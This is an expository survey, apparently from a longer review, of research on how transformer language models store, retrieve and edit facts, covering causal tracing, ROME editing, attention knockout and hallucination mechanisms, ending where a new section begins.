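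These theorems mostly show that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them. However, Nichani and colleagues proved that training succeeds for a simplified model whose token vectors are all at right angles to one another. When there are many more subjects than relations, that model first learns to answer from the relation alone, so when asked for the capital of France, it names a capital, but not necessarily Paris. This resembles the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues saw before their models learned about individuals.

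Other researchers have calculated the parameters of a fact-storing MLP directly instead of training it. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) constructs an MLP with $W$ parameters that stores a number of facts proportional to $W/\log W$, and a transformer block can retrieve them. An earlier paper, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), got transformers to use such an MLP by simplifying the rest of the block, for example by removing the residual connections that normally carry the hidden state past each step. Its result is therefore weak evidence about how ordinary models work.

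### Facts in the subject's own vector

In Nichani and colleagues' constructions, the vector for a subject is a random label and the matrices store the facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) put the facts in the vector. A vector for Conti could have separate blocks of numbers for his birthplace, occupation and native language. The MLP then only has to select the block for the requested attribute. It can do so by adding a large negative number to all the other blocks, which its nonlinear function then turns into zeros.

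They proved that for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, vectors with

$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

dimensions are enough, with an MLP whose width grows at the same rate. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only a fixed amount to $d$. The facts do not take up less room overall, because every subject needs its own vector of $d$ numbers. They have moved from the layers into the table of token vectors.

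To see whether training finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 128 dimensions, the models learned every fact for up to 16 relations. When the researchers kept the subject vectors fixed at random values, the models needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. In tests with eight relations, the number of dimensions needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the vectors were trained, but much faster when they were fixed.

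A separate experiment tested what the MLP had learned. The researchers froze a trained model, made up new random facts, and calculated new subject vectors that encoded the new answers in the same way that the original vectors encoded the original answers. The frozen MLP got many of the new facts right. An MLP that had memorised particular pairs of subject and answer could not have done this.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models with too few dimensions, between 24 and 48, for 16 relations. In 78 to 84% of the errors, the model gave the right subject's answer to a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. The researchers say the errors are reminiscent of hallucinations in which a model confuses one capital with another, but that confusion is more like mixing up two subjects, which accounted for few of the errors. In their data, all relations also share one set of answers,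 so giving the answer to another relation still looks reasonable. In a real model, the same failure would put Conti's occupation where his birthplace belongs, but wrong answers from real models are usually of the correct type.

The theory also covers questions that combine facts, such as who the mother of someone's wife is. To answer in a single pass, a model needs either a very wide MLP or subject vectors that already contain the answers to all such combinations. For chains of $k$ relations, the size of those vectors grows as $R^k$. If the model can write the wife's name first, it can then look up her vector and needs no extra room for combinations.

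### Keys and values in trained models

None of this establishes what happens in a model trained on ordinary text. Most researchers looked first at the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a transformer's layers. For an input vector $x$, an MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. This has the same form as a lookup in a linear associative memory, except for $f$. Each unit in the middle has a key $k_i$, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the hidden state.

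In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined the keys of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten keys per layer, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to what the text meant, for example to text about television shows or text that ends partway through a range of times.

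The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's final matrix to find which token got the highest score. They compared that token with the one that came next in the text that activated the unit most. The two matched for almost no units in the lower layers and for up to 3.5% in the upper ones. The upper-layer rate is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it leaves most values unexplained. The method also assumes that all layers represent tokens in the same way as the last one, which may be false for the lower layers.

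A layer's output usually combines the contributions of many units. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token ranked highest by the layer as a whole was not the top-ranked token of any single unit. When it did match a single unit's top token, the token was often a very common word or the input was very short. The patterns that Geva and colleagues report are mostly kinds of text, not facts about particular subjects. The experiment supports the description of MLP layers as memories, but not the idea that each fact has its own unit.

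### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the units behind particular facts in BERT-base, which has 36,864 of them. They took cloze prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and gave each unit, or neuron, a score for its contribution to the right answer. If $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when its activation is $w$, the score is

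$$\bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

The left side adds up the effect of raising the neuron gradually from zero to its normal activation, so the score is how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were off. Dai and colleagues kept the highest-scoring neurons for each prompt. To remove neurons that respond to grammar or particular words, they then discarded those that did not recur across most wordings of the same fact.

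About four neurons remained for each fact. Turning them off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. The neurons for Dublin as the capital of Ireland were most active on web sentences that state this fact, and much less active on sentences that mention Dublin and Ireland together without stating it.

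These results are weaker evidence for compact storage than they seem. The researchers adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average number of neurons fell between two and five, so the small number partly reflects their choice of cut-off. They also selected neurons that lowered the probability when turned off, so that effect was expected, and most of the probability usually remained. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none, which suggests that some neurons belong to a relation rather than to a single fact.

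In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Turning off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which merely tends to occur with plural nouns. Turning off such neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases.

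They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use, not knowledge. The experiment shows that the method is not specific to facts, but not that facts are stored elsewhere, since a memory for patterns could also hold the pattern that links Ireland to Dublin.

### Causal tracing

Dai and colleagues looked only at the position of the blank. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, which covers every position and layer. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is Seattle.

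1. In the clean run, the researchers give the model the prompt and save all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", so that the model can hardly tell what the subject is. The probability of Seattle falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved hidden state, and let the model compute the rest. If the probability of Seattle recovers, that hidden state carried information needed for the answer.

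"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Hidden states just before the answer also mattered, as expected, but such a large effect so early in the sentence was unexpected.

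The researchers then restored the outputs of the attention and MLP layers separately. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. In another test, they held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so the state's effect must have passed through the MLP layers above it.

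Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the position where the model predicts the answer. They suspected that any of these layers could store any fact.

### Rewriting a fact

To test this, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single fact by changing one matrix. It treats the second matrix $W$ of one MLP layer as a linear associative memory. The key is the input to this matrix, which consists of the activations of the layer's middle units, and the value is the matrix's output.

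Suppose we want the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME first finds the key $k_*$ for the subject by running the model on texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random beginning, and averaging the activations at the last token. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer Paris when the layer outputs it at that token. The search penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise stays the same.

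ROME then replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

If we multiply both sides by $k_*$, the fraction becomes $v_* - Wk_*$, so the new matrix returns exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text, and its inverse directs the change away from common keys so that it disturbs other facts as little as possible. If $C$ were the identity matrix and $k_*$ had length 1, the change would be $(v_* - Wk_*)k_*^\top$, which has the same form as one term in the sum for the associative memory.

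Meng and colleagues tested the edits on CounterFact, a collection of false statements that they wrote for this purpose. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. They also tested paraphrases, and similar subjects whose answers should not change. The results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent, were:

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
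|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training on the new fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, the same mistake it had made before the edit. When one layer was instead changed by ordinary training, the model ranked the new answer above the correct one for about 60% of similar subjects, up from 22%. ROME worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects on average.

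### What a successful edit shows

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. Tracing pointed to different layers for different facts, and for many facts, those layers were outside the range researchers usually edit. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work better in layers where its tracing effect is larger.

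The tracing effect did not predict how well edits worked. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at -0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME works in almost every layer. Its average score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the results varied more, and tracing still never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

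This may be because a transformer adds up the outputs of its layers. If a model's components together contribute 8 to the score for Seattle and 2 to the score for Paris, an edit to one layer that adds 10 to the score for Paris changes the answer, even if every contribution to Seattle is still there. The edited layer doesn't have to be one that contributed to Seattle. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others.

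A successful edit therefore shows that a small change in one place can make the model state a new fact, and that later layers can use the changed layer's output. It does not show that training had stored the old fact there, or that the edit removed it. Successful edits are also not specific to MLP layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a type of language model that does not use attention, on the grounds that any matrix can be treated as an associative memory.

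Edits also change only part of a fact. After Niu and colleagues changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with Rome, but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada and "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues had already noted that their editing method, ROME, changes a fact in only one direction, and that changing the reverse requires a second edit.

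Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested this more widely with about 5,000 edits and questions about what follows from them. If Lionel Messi moves to a team in Miami, for instance, the country he lives in should change too. Their questions covered six requirements, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

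- Carminowe should now have Prince as a sibling.
- The professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's.
- Carminowe should be a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- The edit should also hold for Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson.
- Prince's sister, Tyka Nelson, should still be his sister.
- His mother should stay the same.

Across five models, three editing methods usually changed the edited fact itself but did poorly on most of these requirements. Larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the parameters, gave the best results, so the models could produce at least some of the right conclusions when the prompt included the fact.

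These failures could occur because the model stores related facts separately, in which case even a perfect edit to one would leave the others unchanged. Or the edit may store a fact differently than training does. ROME searches for any value that makes the model give the new answer to a particular prompt, and that value need not resemble a fact the model learned from text. Cohen and colleagues' results do not distinguish between these explanations, so they are stronger evidence against the editing methods than against storage in MLP layers.

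### Tests on newer models

Most of this work used BERT or early GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models, including some from the Llama and Qwen families. For each model, they used 100 facts that it predicted correctly. In GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, restoring early MLP outputs at the last token of the subject helped most, as Meng and colleagues had found. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, restoring early attention outputs helped more. The same was true of a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had made it by further training a Qwen model, so the two results are hardly independent.

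Their second test contradicted this. When they kept the early attention outputs in the Qwen models at their corrupted values, the tracing effect barely fell. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the test. They ran a third test, in which they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention did more damage than removing early MLP layers, which agrees with the tracing result. But a token can be related to the subject without answering the question. Early attention may also matter because it combines the pieces of a name, such as "Space", "Need" and "le", which a model must do before it can recall anything about the Space Needle.

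Ravfogel and colleagues looked in five newer models, including Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, for the kind of subject vector their theory predicts. For each relation, they trained a separate linear probe to predict the output vector of the right answer from the hidden state at the last token of a name, then tested it on other subjects. On T-REx facts that the models knew, the probes ranked the right answer's first token above every other token in the vocabulary in 53 to 55% of cases, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The probes worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers.

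Earlier layers in these models must therefore add much of the information as the model processes the name, whereas in the one-layer construction the facts are already part of the token vectors. This could reconcile the two theories. Earlier layers would act as an associative memory that fills in a subject's attributes, and later layers would select the attribute needed to answer the question. So far the evidence for this in large models is only correlational, because the researchers did not change the hidden states to see whether the answers changed. Some of the probes' success may also come from clues in the names, as in the LAMA tests.

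## How a fact is retrieved while the model answers

In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes at the start, and the model has to predict the answer, Apple, at the end. Wherever a model stores this fact, attention heads have to carry something from the name to the final position. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) disabled parts of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and measured how much the predictions worsened, to find out what the heads carry and in which layers. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it had completed correctly, so their results describe successful recall.

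### From the name to the answer

Geva and colleagues divide recall into three steps:

1. While the model processes the subject's name, its early and middle layers add many of the subject's attributes to the hidden state at the last token of the name. This step is called enrichment.
2. Attention heads bring information about the relation, such as "is owned by", to the final position.
3. Later attention heads at the final position read the subject's enriched hidden state and extract the attribute that the prompt asks for.

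The evidence for this order comes from an experiment called attention knockout. A head at position $i$ gives each position $j$ that it can read the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{a_{ik}}}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the head's score for that pair of positions. If we replace $a_{ij}$ with minus infinity, the weight becomes zero and the head gets nothing from position $j$. Causal tracing looks for hidden states that carry information, whereas knockout tests the connections between them. The researchers blocked a connection in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, since information blocked in a single layer could get through in the next.

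Stopping the final position from reading the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens instead lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this happened in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the subject's attributes do, including in prompts with a different word order.

To see what enrichment adds, Geva and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the name and multiplied it by the model's final matrix, as if the model were about to predict a word from it. For Iron Man, the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They measured what share of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the name's original token vectors gave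 only about 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J, so the layers must add most of the attributes.

Most of the information a model adds about a subject as it processes the subject's name comes from the early MLP layers. In one experiment on GPT-2 XL, the subject's representation at layer 40 was decoded into words, and the share of the top words that related to the subject was measured. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero lowered that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

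The share counts any word related to the subject, even if it is not true of the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The hidden state can therefore contain information that could lead to a wrong answer before the model processes the rest of the question.

For the last step, the researchers examined what each attention layer adds at the final position. In 68.2% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL, taken alone, ranked the eventual answer first. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens reduced that share to 30.2%. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the attention heads were selecting it from many other attributes, not just copying the top one.

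Some attention heads apparently store facts themselves. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, at least one head's parameters linked one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer, placing the answer among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

### Reading an attribute with one matrix

If the subject's hidden state already contains its attributes, a simple calculation might be enough to read one of them. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace everything the model does between the subject's hidden state $s$ in a middle layer and the last hidden state $o$, from which it predicts the answer, with one formula for each relation:

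$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix $W$ is calculated from eight examples of the relation rather than trained. It is the average, across those examples, of how a small change in $s$ would change $o$. This average underestimates the size of the changes, and the number $\beta$ corrects for that.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the formula on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For almost half of the relations, its top token matched the model's for more than 60% of subjects. The formula did much worse on the original token vectors, so it depends on enrichment. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J had named the right person for 69 companies. The researchers suspect there are too many possible names for a single layer to encode them all this way.

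The formula can also run backwards. GPT-J associates Miles Davis with the trumpet and Cat Stevens with the guitar. If $o$ and $o'$ are the last hidden states for the two musicians, then changing the hidden state for Miles Davis by

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

should make the model predict "guitar" for him. Such edits worked for most relations, and nearly always more often than the formula had matched the model's own predictions. So the model does seem to use the information that the matrix reads.

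In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The formula matched the model's answers for the capitals of 87.5% of countries, but for the fathers of only 7.5% of people. To find out why, they built a second formula from the neutral prompt "X is known for", using no information about the relation to be tested, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answers. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with how well the relation's own formula matched the model.

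Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linear decoding works best for attributes that are prominent in the subject's hidden state. The correlation was lower in six other models, between 0.43 and 0.69. For some of these models, simply applying the model's final matrix to the hidden state predicted success about as well or better.

Both studies compare only the first token of each answer, which can make the formula look better than it is. When asked where 91 people had studied, OLMo 3 began its answer with "University" for 54 of them, and a formula can match that token without identifying which university.

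### Adding up the contributions

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that attention heads in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model are less selective than the three-step description suggests, where heads extract only the requested attribute. The researchers calculated how much each head adds to the score of each possible answer, and which position in the prompt that contribution comes from.

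Some attention heads, which Chughtai and colleagues call subject heads, attend mainly to the subject and raise the scores of its attributes whatever the question is. One such head raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is which country he is from. Relation heads attend mainly to the words for the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as a range of countries, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the final position also raise the scores of many answers of the right type, but they do not raise the correct one more than the others.

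The model adds together the contributions of these components, so no single component has to identify the answer. "Italy" scores highest for the Colosseum because its score is raised both as something associated with the Colosseum and as a country. Nichani and colleagues' construction for attention works in the same way. This addition may also explain why no single attention layer ranked the answer first in about a third of Geva and colleagues' prompts.

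The runners-up also fit this account. They include other answers to the same question and other attributes of the same subject:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | France | Belgium | Paris |
| The Colosseum is in the country of | Italy | Albania | Rome |
| Alan Turing is a professor at the university of | Manchester | Cambridge | Edinburgh |

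The evidence comes mostly from one model and 106 prompts about well-known subjects. Chughtai and colleagues classify an attention head as a subject head if at least ten times as much of its support for the right answer comes from the subject as from the relation. They acknowledge that such boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, and they didn't measure how important each mechanism is overall.

An invented example shows how this arithmetic can produce wrong answers of the right type. Suppose that a model has to complete "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", and that the only candidates are Rome, Florence and Naples. The relation heads add 4 to the score of every city. Rome gets another 2 because it is common in the training text, and Florence and Naples get 1 each. Whatever the model has stored about Conti adds $s$ to Florence. The scores are then 6 for Rome, $5 + s$ for Florence and 5 for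 Naples, and softmax gives these probabilities:

| Signal from the subject | Rome | Florence | Naples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0$ | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| $s = 1$ | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| $s = 3$ | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

With $s = 0$, the model has nothing about Conti and still gives Rome a probability of 0.58. A word that isn't a city and gets no contributions would have a score of 0, and its probability would be only about a four-hundredth of Rome's. (A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of such words, so a real model needs a larger contribution than 4 to keep their total probability low.) The relation heads keep the answer within the right category, but they can't help the model choose between cities. The 4 cancels when we divide Florence's probability by Rome's:

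$$\frac{p(\text{Florence})}{p(\text{Rome})} = \frac{e^{5+s}}{e^{6}} = e^{s-1}$$

Florence is the more likely answer only if $s$ is greater than 1. With $s = 0.5$, the model has stored something true about Conti, but Rome still has a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.31 for Florence. A stronger signal from the subject or a smaller initial advantage for Rome would correct this answer.

### The same steps in newer models

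Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2023. Tests on newer models mostly use ones that are no larger, but they cover other model families.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied enrichment in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the hidden state at the name by copying it from a given layer into all the later layers. On average, the model could still give the right answer when they froze the state as early as layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama, or layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. This agrees with the previous finding that enrichment happens early.

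They then looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name. In all the other layers before the cut-off, they replaced the name's hidden state with one for a different subject, such as Bill Gates. About five layers were enough in Llama and seven in Qwen, and they were often not adjacent. When they let the search continue into later layers, they found a different set that also worked for more than 80% of the facts.

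Hochman and colleagues conclude that no single layer is responsible for a fact. They suggest this could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that tracing did not identify, because an edit only has to change some necessary step. But they don't know whether a model uses the alternative layers when nobody interferes with it. In addition, most of their prompts put the relation before the name, so the model could have been looking up only the requested attribute. We therefore can't tell from their results whether newer models add as many unrequested attributes as GPT-2 XL does.

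*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) used knockout to study facts that change over time, with prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". It tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families. Blocking the subject's tokens from attending to the year damaged recall most in the early and middle layers, while blocking the final position from attending to it damaged recall in later layers.

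Enrichment can depend on context as well as on the name. When the researchers took Ronaldo's hidden state from a prompt about one year and inserted it into a prompt about another, the score of the first year's team rose and that of the second year's team fell. The scores of his other teams hardly changed. The final position also receives the year directly, and the MLP layers there turn it into a preference for the right team. When Niwa and colleagues held the outputs of those layers fixed, this direct effect almost disappeared. The layers can therefore do more than raise the scores of all answers of the right type, which is the role Chughtai and colleagues had described.

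The effects of the two routes are nearly additive. Niwa and colleagues left one route open at a time and measured how much it increased the correct team's lead in score over a rival team. In three of the models, the sum of the two increases was within 5% of the increase with both routes open. In the DeepSeek model, the sum was 7% lower.

They also identified the 10% of attention heads whose reading of the subject changed most when the relation changed. Removing what these heads took from the subject's last token changed 52 to 67% of the correct answers, while removing comparable contributions from randomly chosen heads changed only 8 to 12%. Newer models therefore also seem to use attention heads to extract facts, at least for facts that they recall correctly.

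The role of the early MLP layers in enrichment is less certain. Choe and colleagues found that early attention mattered more in Qwen models, although one of their tests contradicted this. Results also differed between Llama models. Disabling early attention clearly reduced the number of related words that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced, while the 8-billion-parameter version depended more on early MLP layers.

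### Failed enrichment and failed extraction

A model that recalls facts in these steps can fail at more than one of them. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to count the failures at each step. They gave three models about 80,000 prompts from ParaRel. For each wrong answer, they checked how highly the output of each MLP layer at the subject's last token ranked the correct answer.

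If the correct answer never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, Yu and colleagues counted the error as failed enrichment. If it did, they counted the error as failed extraction, because the model had apparently retrieved the answer and then not selected it. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Right answers | Errors from failed enrichment | Errors from failed extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
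| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 49.7 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 24.8 | 30.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.6 | 67.3 | 32.7 |

The shares for failed extraction are probably too high, because an answer can meet the criterion by chance. It only has to rank in the top 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary, or 320 tokens, in one of 32 layers. If the rankings were random and independent, the probability of this would be $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or 28%. Rankings in neighbouring layers are not independent, which lowers the probability, but a model can also rank Florence highly for anyone with an Italian name, which raises it. On the other hand, an MLP layer may encode an attribute in a form that can't be decoded with the final matrix, and this method would count the attribute as missing.

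Yu and colleagues also tested the division by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors. They kept only the cases in which the noise made the model prefer the correct answer, then restored the original output of one component at a time to see which ones brought the error back. They conclude that failed enrichment comes mainly from the lower MLP layers and failed extraction from the upper attention layers.

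They report that failed enrichment tends to affect little-known subjects and often leads to nonsensical answers. Going by the Conti example, the model would instead name a common city when the subject contributes nothing, so in the nonsensical cases the relation probably contributed little as well. When extraction failed, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

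Enrichment can also add attributes of the wrong subject. When Rohweder and colleagues applied their neutral formula to Barry Sobel, an actor, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust". They think the model confused him with Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its whistleblowing service. The last few tokens of a name seem to determine much of what the model retrieves, and an unusual first name may not be enough to correct the error.

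Hernandez and colleagues deliberately produced the clearest cases of failed extraction. They wrote a false sentence such as "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice and had GPT-J complete it a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer to only 2% of 11,891 such prompts, although it had stored all of these facts. The researchers then applied the formula for the relation to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject. The formula ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%. The hidden state often still contained the attribute, even when the model repeated the false sentence. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary questions.

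### Popular facts that displace rarer ones

In the example, Rome started out more likely because it was common in general. Part of the question can also make a wrong answer more likely. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for outstanding female AI scientists. It named Fei-Fei Li, but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. By their count, the model's training text mentioned male AI scientists 431 times and female ones never. In this effect, which they call knowledge overshadowing, the answer fits the part of the question that has the more popular associations but not the rest.

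Zhang and colleagues made up facts from random tokens so that they could control how often each fact appeared. Suppose the training text says that A with B leads to C, and that A with D leads to E. If the first statement appears 100 times as often as the second, the model can predict well during training by associating A with C and giving little weight to whether B or D follows. It may then answer C when the prompt is A with D, although no training text says that A with D leads to C.

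The researchers measured how often the rare prompt produced the common answer, relative to how often the common prompt did. For Llama 2 7B, this rate was 78.5% with 10 common statements for each rare one and 100% with 100. In a task with sentences about where events took place, the rate rose from 51.2% to 74.4% for Llama 2 and from 28.8% to 76.0% for GPT-J. Making A longer compared with B and D also raised the rate. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports the same effect of frequency in models trained from scratch on synthetic data, so the effect does not depend on earlier training.

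Zhang and colleagues also say that overshadowing affects larger models more, because they generalise more readily. Their evidence is mixed. Most of the comparisons are between models that differ in design and training data as well as size. Within the Pythia family, the average rate on random tokens rose only from 77.3% at 160 million parameters to 82.1% at 2.8 billion.

The rates also don't show at which step recall fails. The model may never have stored the rare fact, or it may have stored it too weakly to overcome the common one. In the additive account, these cases are $s = 0$ and $0 < s < 1$, and both give the same wrong answer.

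### Questions that need two facts

The steps of recall have to happen in order, which causes trouble when one fact depends on another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall that his wife was Yoko Ono. If the prompt had named Lennon, the early layers could have added his attributes to the representation of his name. Instead, the model has to use some of its layers to identify him, which leaves fewer for retrieving his wife's name.

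In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of both retrievals in Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They found substantial evidence that the models internally identify the person who links the two facts, and this evidence was stronger in larger models. They found only moderate evidence that the models then use that person to find the second fact, and it did not grow stronger with size.

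In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues offer an explanation. They found that models identify the middle person in early layers but begin to retrieve the second fact only in later ones, which may no longer contain it. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the model could process it again. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, this produced the right answer for at least one pair of layers. That figure is generous because they tried many pairs. Hochman and colleagues' alternative layers suggest that models can also retrieve some facts fairly late, which may help explain why they often answer two-step questions correctly.

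In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two of these facts learned from separate documents unless they wrote out the intermediate step. They could succeed without writing it out when one of the facts was real and came from their original training, so the failure is not a general limit of the architecture. It may depend on how a model learned the facts. A few passes of fine-tuning may store a fact in fewer layers than the original training on varied web text does, but the researchers did not examine the models' internals to test this.

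## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model may correctly name a band's bassist when its prompt contains the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, but fail when the prompt is only a short question. If the opening doesn't mention the bassist, the name probably came from the model's parameters, so the second answer is a failure of recall. Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to count such failures.

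### Ten tasks for each fact

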